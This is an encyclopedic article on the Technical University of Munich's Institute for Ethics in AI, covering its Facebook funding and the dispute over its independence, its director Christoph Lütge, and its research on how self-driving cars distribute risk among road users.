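# The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich

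## How the institute was founded and who directs it

The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) was founded in 2019 as a research institute of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a public university funded mostly by the state of Bavaria. Christoph Lütge, a philosopher who works on business ethics, has directed it from the start. Its researchers study the ethical problems of building and using artificial intelligence (AI), usually in teams that combine engineers, computer scientists or doctors with philosophers and social scientists. The IEAI says its top priority is to produce guidelines for developing and using AI ethically. It also runs conferences and belongs to several international networks. Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) provided the institute's initial funding, and much of the public debate about the institute has concerned whether it could be independent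 of the company.

### The announcement and the opening

Facebook announced its support in January 2019 at DLD (Digital Life Design), a yearly technology conference in Munich. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the support there to Lütge and to Thomas Hofmann, a vice president of TUM, according to the university's release, IEAI's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. The announcement came over the weekend before Williams (2019) wrote about it on 22 January in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new*.

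Facebook's director of applied machine learning, Quiñonero Candela, explained the company's reasons in a blog post, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He wrote that AI "poses complex problems which industry alone cannot answer", so Facebook wanted academic work on safety, privacy, fairness and transparency alongside its own tools for detecting bias in its models. He said the company chose Munich because of TUM's high standing in AI research and Germany's early work on ethical rules for AI, including government guidelines on self-driving cars. Facebook also hoped to "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals", though a TUM spokesperson told Williams that researchers would be free to ignore that advice.

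Kahn (2019), in *Facebook Endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM*, wrote that German lawmakers had criticised Facebook for failing to police hate speech and misinformation, and that the company had responded in part by helping to fund German non-profits that worked against right-wing propaganda. The blog post left this out. It seems fair to see the gift partly as a response to the same criticism, though Facebook never described it that way.

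TUM said in its press release that the institute was part of an existing plan to expand the humanities and social sciences under the name "Human-Centered Engineering", and that Facebook's money only sped the plan up. It described the money as a gift "without further specifications", while Facebook wrote of a partnership. TUM's description was disputed after the letter setting the terms became public.

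Facebook put the gift at $7.5 million over five years, while TUM put it at €6.5 million. *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gave €6.6 million, and the British press gave £5.7 million or £5.8 million. These figures all refer to the same gift. At that month's exchange rate of roughly $1.14 to the euro, $7.5 million was about €6.6 million, which TUM apparently rounded down. Facebook called the grant "initial" and expected the institute to look for other funders, as dpa's *Facebook supports research into artificial intelligence in Munich* (2019) also reported.

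The institute officially opened on 7 October 2019. Hofmann, by then president of TUM, and Lütge appeared with Dorothee Bär, the federal government's commissioner for digital affairs. TUM (2019) again put the donation at €6.5 million and said that it came with no conditions or expectations. It also presented the first research projects, which had total funding of about €2.3 million. One was to turn ethical theories into algorithms that steer a self-driving car when a collision is unavoidable. Three more were about whether doctors should use machine learning in everyday decisions such as prescribing a drug, how to regulate and certify AI software, and factory workers who feel that networked machines are watching them.

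The remaining two projects dealt with social media, Facebook's own business. In one, researchers planned to model how hate speech and false news spread in online "firestorms", and to examine what part the platforms' algorithms play and who bears responsibility. In the other, they planned to study whether automated messages could persuade people who spread false news to reconsider, and whether sending such messages would violate the recipients' privacy. At least at the outset, the institute was willing to study its donor's most awkward subject, though what the researchers later published is a better test of that willingness than their plans.

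### Its place in the university and its governing bodies

TUM founded the institute inside the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS), which it had set up in 2012 to study how science, technology and society affect one another. In January 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the state parliament, asked the Bavarian science ministry what the institute's task was, who would work there and how TUM would protect it from its donor's influence. According to the ministry's answer, printed in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), the MCTS had 58 research staff, four professorships, two leaders of junior research groups and 13 administrators. The institute would have its own researchers and managing director, and the MCTS would coordinate its research priorities. The ministry cited an independent advisory board and TUM's binding code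 of conduct for fundraising as safeguards against the donor's influence.

The institute now belongs to the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology. Lütge's official IEAI biography, *Prof. Dr. Christoph Lütge*, lists him in both that school and the School of Management.

Two bodies share oversight of the research. The first, a Research Selection Committee, decides on matters concerning the institute's projects. IEAI's *Governance* lists its members as Lütge, the sociologist of science Sabine Maasen, and Eugenia Conceição-Heldt, who holds a chair in European and global governance. The page identifies Lütge as the institute's director and the other two by their TUM chairs.

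The international advisory board brings in outsiders. TUM announced it on 3 June 2019, and IEAI's *TUM convenes advisory board of the Institute for Ethics in AI* gives the six members whom Wolfgang Herrmann, Hofmann's predecessor as president, had appointed:

- Petra Ahrweiler, professor of the sociology of technology and innovation at the University of Mainz
- Anton Losinger, a Catholic auxiliary bishop in Augsburg responsible for bioethics and social policy
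- Christoph Meinel, director of the Hasso Plattner Institute for digital engineering in Potsdam
- Hannes Schwaderer, head of the chip maker Intel's German business and president of Initiative D21, a non-profit network for the digital society
- Dieter Spath, president of acatech, the German academy of engineering
- Zuzanna Warso of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw

Facebook has no seat, as both Lütge and the university stressed at the time. The technology industry does have one, through Schwaderer.

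The extent of the board's power is less clear. In June 2019 TUM said the board would play a central part in selecting projects and would apply strict rules in ranking applications. But according to the governance page, the committee of three decides on projects, while the board evaluates the institute's progress and recommends future directions. The difference matters because only the board has members from outside TUM. If the board merely advises, the director and two TUM colleagues choose what the institute studies.

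The current membership of these bodies is also uncertain. In May 2026 the governance page still listed the six board members with the same job titles as in June 2019 and described the board's work in the future tense. Nobody seems to have revised that part of the page in seven years. Both bodies formally exist, but the page is weak evidence that the board still meets or that its membership is unchanged.

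Applicants for the first round of money had to work in pairs, one from engineering and one from the social sciences, and at least one of the two had to be a TUM scientist. The money paid for people on temporary contracts. Lütge told Times Higher Education, in *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), that it would go to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, with no new permanent professorships. He saw this as a safeguard because an institute without permanent salaries to cover has less need of a second grant, and so less reason to avoid annoying Facebook. That is true of the university's budget, but it is less reassuring for the researchers, since people on short contracts lose their jobs when a grant runs out.

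### Christoph Lütge

Lütge, born in 1969, studied business informatics and philosophy, received his doctorate from the Technical University of Braunschweig in 1999 and qualified as a professor at LMU Munich in 2005. Since 2010 he has held the Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics at TUM, a privately endowed chair named after the then chief executive of Siemens.

Lütge came to AI largely through work on automated driving. In 2016 Alexander Dobrindt, the federal transport minister, appointed him to the German ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which wrote the guidelines that Facebook later gave as a reason for choosing Germany. Since 2018 he has also sat on the scientific board of AI4People, a European initiative on AI ethics. Quiñonero Candela's blog post named AI4People among the groups Facebook already worked with, so Lütge and Facebook had an indirect link before the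 gift, though this does not show how Facebook chose him.

His field is order ethics, an approach to business ethics that relies more on the rules under which firms compete than on the character of the people who run them to bring about moral improvement. *Die Moral in der Marktwirtschaft* (2011), an interview in TUM's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, introduced him as a man who was tired of stories about evil capitalism and thought that morality and the market economy belong together.

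An invented example shows how the argument runs. Suppose that five dye works stand on one river. Each earns 50 cents on a metre of cloth, and cleaning the waste water would cost 80 cents a metre. An owner who cleans the water while the other four do not must either lose 30 cents on every metre or raise the price and watch the customers leave. Even an owner who cares about the river will therefore go on polluting it, or go out of business. Preaching to the five owners changes nothing in this calculation. A law that obliges all of them to clean their water, with inspections and with fines that cost more than the cleaning, does change it: everyone's costs rise by the same 80 cents, and the decent owner no longer pays a penalty for decency. The law works just as well if all five owners care only about profit. (It works less well if a sixth dye works across the border can sell into the same market.)

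Lütge has extended the idea from firms to whole societies. In his book *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus* (2015), he examined theories by John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and other political philosophers. On his reading, each theory requires citizens to share some moral quality beyond self-interest, which he called a "moral surplus". He argued that in nearly every case, a society either can be stable without the surplus or cannot count on it, because people's incentives wear it away. He made a partial exception for empathy in the economist Ken Binmore's sense. On this account, a modern society holds together because its members gain from the rules they live under.

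If good rules can lead selfish firms to behave well, then a firm's selfishness is not in itself a reason to refuse its money. Lütge told Times Higher Education that his work had led him to see nothing wrong with companies funding research to improve their reputations. He said it was acceptable for Facebook to gain some standing if the institute helped make algorithms fairer or safer for many people, but that Facebook could not just hand over the money and then ignore the findings. In *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he likewise told the German Center for Research and Innovation (DWIH) in New York that money that advances ethics and helps the users of AI is good for all sides.

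The reasoning is weaker for the gift than for the dye works, where the owners' motives stop mattering only because an enforceable rule binds all five. Whether Facebook's motives mattered likewise depended on the rules that bound it, which were the terms of the gift.

Lütge's views on regulating AI raise a similar difficulty. In the New York interview he advised caution about binding law, though an order ethicist might be expected to call for it early on. Digital markets were still changing fast, and he thought a badly aimed law could stifle useful innovation, so he preferred to begin with ethical guidelines that all parts of society help to write. This is consistent with order ethics, which counts informal rules as rules too. But a voluntary guideline on the river would leave the polluter's advantage of 80 cents a metre untouched, and the same would hold for AI companies unless breaking a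 guideline had consequences for them, such as losing customers or staff. Lütge did not oppose regulation as such. He thought that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, could on the whole increase trust in digital technology and might serve as a model for other regions.

In 2021 the Bavarian cabinet dismissed Lütge from the Bavarian Ethics Council over his public criticism of hard lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. The council has advised the state's premier, Markus Söder, and his government since October 2020. Its chair, according to Bayerische Staatskanzlei's *Bayerischer Ethikrat*, is the former Lutheran regional bishop Susanne Breit-Keßler. An interviewer for dSPACE, a company that makes test systems for vehicle electronics, later summed up Lütge's position as being that the lockdowns caused too much collateral damage. A government spokesman said that his repeated public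 statements were incompatible with the responsibilities of the post. The council's chair made a narrower complaint, that Lütge had created the impression that the council had authorised his personal opinions. Lütge denied this in interviews and continued to criticise the lockdowns. He kept his professorship and remained director of the institute, at a university that gets most of its money from the same state government.

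## What Facebook's gift allowed, and the dispute over independence

Throughout 2019 TUM maintained that Facebook had attached no conditions to its gift. In February Lütge told Times Higher Education that "clear statements" on paper left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. He said he would not have gone ahead otherwise.

The university kept that paper confidential, but parts of it came out in the German press late in 2019. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on it, and Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences who had criticised the gift from the start, wrote about it in the Tagesspiegel. Its heading was "Facebook Unrestricted Gift Letter". An unrestricted gift is money for research whose topics and results the giver does not prescribe, so the heading fits what Lütge had said. The reported terms went further, though:

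- Facebook would first pay $1.5 million, a fifth of the $7.5 million it had announced.
- Facebook could stop the later payments.
- TUM needed Facebook's written approval to replace Lütge as director.

In the version usually traced to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the stopping clause let Facebook end the funding at any time after the first payment. Other accounts add that it did not have to give reasons. Neither version makes clear whether Facebook had to give notice, or whether TUM could count on money for researchers it had already hired.

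TUM seems to have been right about how it could use the money but wrong about the gift as a whole. It had to get Facebook's approval before changing the director, which is a condition in any ordinary sense of the word. Perhaps TUM meant only that Facebook had set no conditions on the research.

An institute can be free to publish what it likes and still depend on a company for next year's salaries. The dispute was confused partly because people on both sides treated "independence" as one thing. It is clearer if we ask separately who chose the topics, who could publish, who could end the funding, who could replace the director, and who gained in reputation.

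### Topics and publication

TUM chose the topics through the committees it had set up, and Facebook's role was advisory. Quiñonero Candela wrote that an industry perspective would make research proposals more "actionable and impactful", and that Facebook might also share tools and expertise, for instance on algorithmic bias. Lütge confirmed that researchers would exchange "opinions and views" with the company, "but with others too".

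Williams objected that the proposal is one of the most influential stages of research, and that even benign advice at that point could threaten the institute's independence. In a hypothetical case, a researcher proposes to study whether Facebook's ranking of posts helps false stories spread. Somebody at the company sincerely replies that a study of warning labels would be more useful, and offers data for it. The researcher is free to refuse, but only the warning-label study would come with data.

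The tobacco industry's history gives some reason to worry more about funders influencing which topics are studied than about censorship. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with that of cigarette makers, who ran the Council for Tobacco Research. Distinguished scientists advised the council, and by 1986 it claimed more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, because the people in charge of funding, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Facebook had no such veto in Munich, which is an important difference. The parallel is only that sound individual papers do not prove that a funder did not influence the choice of questions.

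The institute appears to be free to publish what it chooses. A Facebook spokesperson told Williams that the institute would not have to report to the company in any way on the selection or publication of its work, and none of the reported clauses contradicts this. That freedom is less useful to anyone who wants to study Facebook itself, since companies guard their systems as trade secrets. Abdalla and Abdalla call critical work nearly impossible without access that the companies themselves must grant, and a right to publish does not include that access.

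### The money and the director

Facebook's power to stop the funding weakens Lütge's argument that temporary posts would reduce the pressure to please the company. The argument works if the first grant is secure, but only a fifth of it was secure under the letter.

The first payment equals one year's share of a five-year grant. A doctorate in Germany usually takes at least three years, so a student hired at the start would have depended on later payments to finish. The projects the institute presented in October 2019 had total funding of about €2.3 million, while the first payment of $1.5 million was worth roughly €1.3 million at the January 2019 exchange rate. Unless a second payment had already arrived or TUM had other money available, the institute had started more work than the guaranteed sum could pay for. Temporary posts reduce the pressure to please Facebook after year five, but do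 little to reduce it in years two to five.

Funders sometimes punish universities in this way. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Williams recalled a case closer to Facebook's business, in which a Google-funded think tank in Washington parted with a team of researchers in 2017 after a senior staff member praised the European Union's decision to fine Google. The praise had allegedly angered the company's chairman, Eric Schmidt. Google did not need to cancel any funding because the think tank removed the critics itself.

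Facebook also had a reason not to use the clause. It had paid partly for goodwill, and cutting off an ethics institute after a critical paper would have brought worse publicity than the paper itself. This probably protected the institute from open retaliation over a prominent finding, but less so from a quiet decision, in a year of budget cuts, not to renew a project that nobody at the company cared about. None of this shows that Facebook ever used the clause or threatened to.

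The director clause is the hardest to reconcile with TUM's description, though a donor who gives because of one professor's work may reasonably want a say if somebody else takes over. The clause let Facebook object to a change of director that the university wanted, but did not let it dismiss Lütge or choose his successor.

Still, Lütge sits on the committee of three that decides on projects, so Facebook's say over who holds his post also gives it an indirect say over topics. The caution about regulation that he had voiced to DWIH New York was also a position that a company facing new laws could easily accept. To appoint a director who took a harder line, TUM would have had to ask Facebook or, presumably, risk losing the remaining payments. A public university would not normally give a company that power over an appointment, and it is difficult to see how it benefited the research.

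### Reputation and "ethics washing"

Nobody seriously disputed that Facebook stood to gain in reputation, but people disagreed about whether that gain was harmless. Williams counted the word "independent" five times in Quiñonero Candela's blog post.

Chris Köver, in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* (2019), called the gift successful marketing. News outlets including the public broadcaster's Tagesschau and the Süddeutsche Zeitung had reported Facebook's commitment to ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it, and Köver thought €6.6 million a low price for such a campaign. Lütge described the arrangement as "win-win". The price was small for a company of Facebook's size, but the coverage was less flattering than a campaign would have been, as journalists were asking within days whether the money would compromise the institute.

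Kreiß went further in January 2019 and accused TUM of turning itself into an extension of Facebook's marketing department. Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist at the Munich School of Philosophy, was also concerned but said he trusted the university. The letter later supported some of Kreiß's suspicion, since it gave Facebook power over the institute. It gave less support to the marketing charge, because the reported clauses deal with payments and the director and do not oblige TUM to promote the company. Julia Powles, who works on technology law at the University of Western Australia, saw the problem in Facebook's business model. She told Williams that the model rests on surveillance of daily life, and that paying for research which "helps insulate it is smart strategy".

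The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, made the broadest criticism. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he described "ethics washing" as cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He said TUM had greatly damaged its reputation by taking the money and that nobody believed Facebook was sincere. Metzinger had himself compromised with industry as a member of the European Union's panel of 52 AI experts, whose guidelines he considered "strongly industry-dominated" but also the best in the world at the time.

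Lütge replied that the institute had "no obligation" towards Facebook. As far as anyone knows, that is true of its research, but it is doubtful for the choice of director. He also conceded that companies sometimes pay for academic guidance to keep regulation away, but argued that Facebook had made clear it was happy to accept government oversight. By July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice had fined the company in a dispute over how it applied the NetzDG, Germany's law on illegal content in social networks. The fine does not prove that Facebook opposed regulation in general, but it suggests that the company found it easier to welcome oversight in principle than to comply with a particular law.

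His most interesting reply was that a company's motives matter less than the outcome. But Metzinger's complaint is about an outcome too. If the existence of an ethics institute persuades lawmakers to wait, the harm from that delay has to be weighed against any benefit from the research. An order ethicist has particular reason to consider that harm, since the delay puts off rules that are supposed to bind every competitor. Metzinger offered no evidence that the institute had delayed any law, and in April 2019 it had not yet begun its research. One of its first projects was to recommend ways of regulating and certifying AI software, which is some evidence that it was not meant to hold regulation back.

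Other academics took positions in between. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology, who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for socially responsible AI, told Times Higher Education that universities had to be "very aware" of ethics washing, but said she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, called it "quite legitimate and positive" for industry to invest in ethics research, as long as companies did not treat this as "absolution" from their responsibilities. Both positions still look reasonable now that the letter has been published, especially Dignum's caution, since outsiders did not then know the terms.

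Magnus Rattray, who directs the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, told Times Higher Education that he would prefer technology companies to pay tax and governments to fund such centres. He was also involved with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, which took company money too. When asked about this, he said that the money stayed within the companies' own projects, and that a national institute could hardly avoid working with firms that hold so much of the data.

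### What the two governments knew

Members of parliament tried to find out the terms of Facebook's gift well before the press did. In Berlin, members of the Left party put 16 questions to the federal government, including whether Facebook was a suitable partner for ethics research after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British firm had gained access to the data of up to 87 million users.

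The federal government answered on 27 February 2019 that third-party funds, meaning research money from outside a university's basic state budget, do not call academic independence into question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). It said that universities decide under state law whether to accept such money and are responsible for protecting academic freedom, and that it would not assess the decision. It also said that nobody had told it about the gift beforehand and that it had no details of the agreement, so its assurance about independence was a general principle that it had not checked against this case.

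Bavaria, which funds TUM and so had more responsibility, gave a stronger assurance. In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, the Green member who had already asked about the institute in January, wanted to know whether the state government knew the contract's contents and what its wording was. The science ministry replied, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), that it did not have the exact text. It also said that a funder must have no influence on the content of research, that this was guaranteed, and that any influence by Facebook was excluded. It based this on what TUM had told it and on much the same safeguards as it had cited in January. It saw no connection with the NetzDG fine and had no concerns about the cooperation.

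In January the ministry had ruled out "influence" by Facebook. By July it was ruling out "any influence", though it still had not seen the letter. Facebook may well have had no influence on the content of research. But the director clause contradicts the ministry's broader claim, because a right to approve the head of an institute is a form of influence even if nobody uses it. The ministry could have asked TUM for the letter before answering. Instead it passed on TUM's assurance, although Osgyan was asking about TUM's own independence.

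### Other centres with company money

Facebook's gift to the Munich institute was one of many such arrangements. Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021) found in *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* that six leading institutes in the European Union had taken tens of millions of pounds from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft over five years, for research on subjects closely related to the companies' business.

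| Centre | Company money, as of 2021 | Known role of the company |
|---|---|---|
| IEAI, Munich | Facebook: $7.5 million announced for five years | No seat on the advisory board; power to stop later payments; approval of a new director |
| Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Berlin | Google: almost €14 million since 2012, a third of its third-party funding | Contract terms not reported by Clarke and colleagues |
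| Brussels Privacy Hub, Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Google: its largest private donor, with at least €50,000 a year for a professor's chair; total undisclosed | A member of Google's EU policy team on the advisory board |
| Network of economists at UCLouvain, Belgium | Google: four years of money for a chair that distributes grants; total undisclosed | Suggests policy debates to study; no say over who gets grants, according to the organisers |

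The Munich institute compares well on some points. Facebook and TUM announced the size of the gift on the first day, whereas the organiser of the Louvain network refused to say how much Google had given. Facebook had no seat on the board, while Google had one in Brussels, where a brochure from the hub's launch in 2014 had also promised sponsors "input" into its work. Munich looks more dependent on its funder, however, because a centre with several funders can lose one and carry on. Google supplied a large but minority share of the Humboldt Institute's outside money, whereas Facebook was the only funder the IEAI could name when it started.

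It is unclear whether the director clause was unusual. Clarke and colleagues report no similar clause elsewhere, but they do not set out the other centres' contracts, so such clauses may be common and TUM's may just be the one that leaked.

Researchers at these institutes told Clarke and colleagues that they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their benefactors. One of them, who wished to remain anonymous, thought the influence was subtler: companies look for academics who already agree with them, and are "trying to amplify the criticism they prefer" rather than silence critics. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, likewise expected funding to affect the questions academics ask more than it distorts their results. On this view, Facebook's choice of Lütge, made before the institute existed, mattered most in Munich, and the director clause then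 helped to keep him in place. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows how Facebook chose him.

### What research on industry funding can show

Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to measure how common such ties were. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). From the professors' websites and published CVs, they recorded who had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They then added those who had worked for one of the companies or had received funding from one for their doctoral or postdoctoral training.

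Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 of 33 (58%) had. Including past jobs and training raised that figure to 32 of 33. The two also looked at 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Ten had at least one author with a financial link to the companies.

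The 97% figure (32 out of 33) includes people whose only link was an internship or a student fellowship years earlier. The figures for direct funding are more informative but far from complete, because 118 of the 267 professors had not published enough to classify. For the ethics authors, 16 out of 49 were unknown. The share who had taken company money would be 39% if none of the 16 had, and 71% if all of them had.

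The 58% is also weak evidence that companies were courting ethicists in particular. Among all the AI professors at these four universities, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is again 58%. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the companies' interest in AI as a whole may be a large confounding factor. They say that their results do not extend to all academics, and they do not claim that the companies meant to distort research.

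These numbers mainly show that company money was already normal in the field when TUM accepted Facebook's. The study recorded who had been paid but did not compare what paid and unpaid professors wrote, so it cannot show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Evidence of an effect at one institute would have to come from its own output, ideally compared with that of a similar institute without a corporate donor. The study's list of 14 large technology companies includes Intel, whose German head TUM had appointed to the IEAI's advisory board.

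## Research on how self-driving cars should distribute risk

The institute announced its self-driving car project, ANDRE (Autonomous Driving Ethics), in 2019 and ran it with TUM's Institute of Automotive Technology. The project was at first about unavoidable collisions, but the researchers soon widened it to ordinary driving. Maximilian Geisslinger, an engineer at the automotive institute, worked on it from 2019 to 2023 and wrote a doctoral thesis about it, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Markus Lienkamp supervised the thesis, and Franziska Poszler of the IEAI was the main partner on the ethical side.

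### From the trolley problem to everyday risk

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly concerned the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) listed three ways in which the trolley problem differs from driving. The deaths in the problem are certain, while a car can only estimate what will happen. The bystander has two options, while a car has a continuous range of paths. And the problem often leaves out how the situation arose, so nobody can tell who was responsible for it.

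They considered a more ordinary case, in which a self-driving car passes between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If the car keeps further left, the cyclist is safer, but the car's passengers face more risk of a collision with the truck, which could injure them badly. If it keeps further right, the cyclist bears more of the risk. Any position in the lane divides the risk somehow, even if no programmer thought about it.

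Manufacturers have a reason to favour passengers. Most people in an earlier survey thought the most moral car was one that minimised total harm, but they tended to prefer riding in one that protected them at all costs. Geisslinger and colleagues also cited a 2014 Google patent on positioning a car in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk, and a 2016 magazine report that Mercedes-Benz would put passengers before pedestrians. They mentioned the European Union's ban on bull bars for endangering people outside the car as a precedent for regulation, although regulating how software plans a path is much more complicated than banning a car part.

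### The German rules of 2017

The researchers wanted an algorithm that would comply with existing guidelines, above all the 20 rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had drawn up in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Besides Lütge, the commission's 14 members included Anton Losinger, later of the institute's advisory board, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Five rules matter most here:

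- **Rule 2:** the state may license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers, "a positive balance of risks".
- **Rule 5:** cars must drive defensively, so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place, and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.
- **Rule 7:** human life comes before animals and property.
- **Rule 8:** a real choice between one life and another depends on the situation, and nobody can program it in a way that is ethically beyond question.
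- **Rule 9:** in an unavoidable accident, a car must not distinguish people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It must not "offset victims against one another" either, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

Rule 9 is hard to apply because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes put one person in more danger to make three others safer, which closely resembles offsetting. Geisslinger and colleagues interpret the commission as distinguishing the two by whether anyone knows yet who the victims will be, and the algorithm depends on this distinction. On this reading, if nobody knows, a program that lowers the expected number of victims doesn't use any particular person as a means to save others.

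### How the algorithm chooses a path

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presented the working version of the algorithm. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2023. TUM (2023) announced the algorithm as the first ethical one to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices. The paper made the narrower claim that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier ethical planner both suited traffic in general and followed the 20 recommendations of a European Commission expert group.

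The planner repeats four steps, ten times a second in Geisslinger's implementation:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds by varying the car's speed and sideways position, and calculates every road user's risk on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that has any. For valid paths the cost covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no path is valid, only risk counts.
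4. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again.

A person's risk is R = p × H, the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. To find p, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a spread of probabilities around the likeliest course. H runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm) and depends mainly on how sharply the collision would change that person's speed:

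Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, and α is the angle of collision. The researchers fitted the constants c to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 15/16 of the change in speed and the car 1/16. The formulas do not include age or gender, as rule 9 requires. Because p and H change along a path, the planner uses the highest value of p × H.

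The ethical choices are in the risk cost, which combines four principles. For n road users:

- **Bayes** is the average risk, J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. Used alone, it can load all the danger onto one person to lower the total.
- **Equality** is the average difference in risk, J_E, taken over all pairs of road users. Used alone, it would prefer two certain deaths to a 1% chance that one person suffers a harm of 0.01.
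- **Maximin**, which goes back to Rawls, is the largest harm that anyone could suffer, J_M = (largest H)^γ, where the constant γ brings the result down to the scale of the other costs. It ignores probability. Used alone, it would inflict a harm of 0.99 on a whole crowd to spare one person a 1% chance of a harm of 1.
- **Responsibility** is J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where r is each road user's share of blame for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

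The full cost, in Geisslinger's thesis, is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where each w is a weight. (In the 2022 paper the last term repeats J_B, an obvious slip that would cancel the Bayes principle.) The minus sign means that risk counts for less if it falls on someone who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who crosses at a red light. Since r stays below 1, that person's risk always counts for something, and the car never gains by increasing it for its own sake. Motor vehicles always get a small r because of their mass.

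Invented numbers show how the principles can disagree. Suppose path A runs close to a cyclist and path B runs closer to a truck, and leave responsibility aside for now:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
| Total risk | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Bayes cost (average) | 0.009 | 0.010 |
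| Equality cost (difference) | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Largest harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Bayes rule, which seeks the lowest total risk, favours A, while the equality rule favours B. Maximin, which is meant to give priority to the worst-off, rates the paths equally because it compares only the harm a collision would cause, not its probability. A collision would hurt the cyclist equally on both paths, though it is twice as likely on A. A rule that compared the largest risks would choose B, but that is not the published rule. With equal weights the car therefore takes B, and it takes A only if Bayes has more than ten times the weight of equality.

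### What the simulation found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing planning software. Some scenarios were recorded on real roads, and others were artificial and designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave equal weight to its principles, the selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard planner ignored risk.

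Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the standard planner performed worst for every group. The ethical planner kept the car's risk close to the selfish planner's level and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* presented this as the main result. In the simulated accidents, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in the risk model.

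For the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the simulation with weights from a survey (0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin) and also tried each principle alone. The figures add up the harm from all the accidents:

| Planner | Self-driving car | All other road users | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
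| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish one. Geisslinger said it shifted harm from them to the self-driving car, but other motorists seem to have borne more of it. Harm to the car rose by 0.51, while harm to road users who were neither pedestrians nor cyclists rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23. Passengers may agree to some extra risk when they get into a self-driving car, but people in other vehicles have not.

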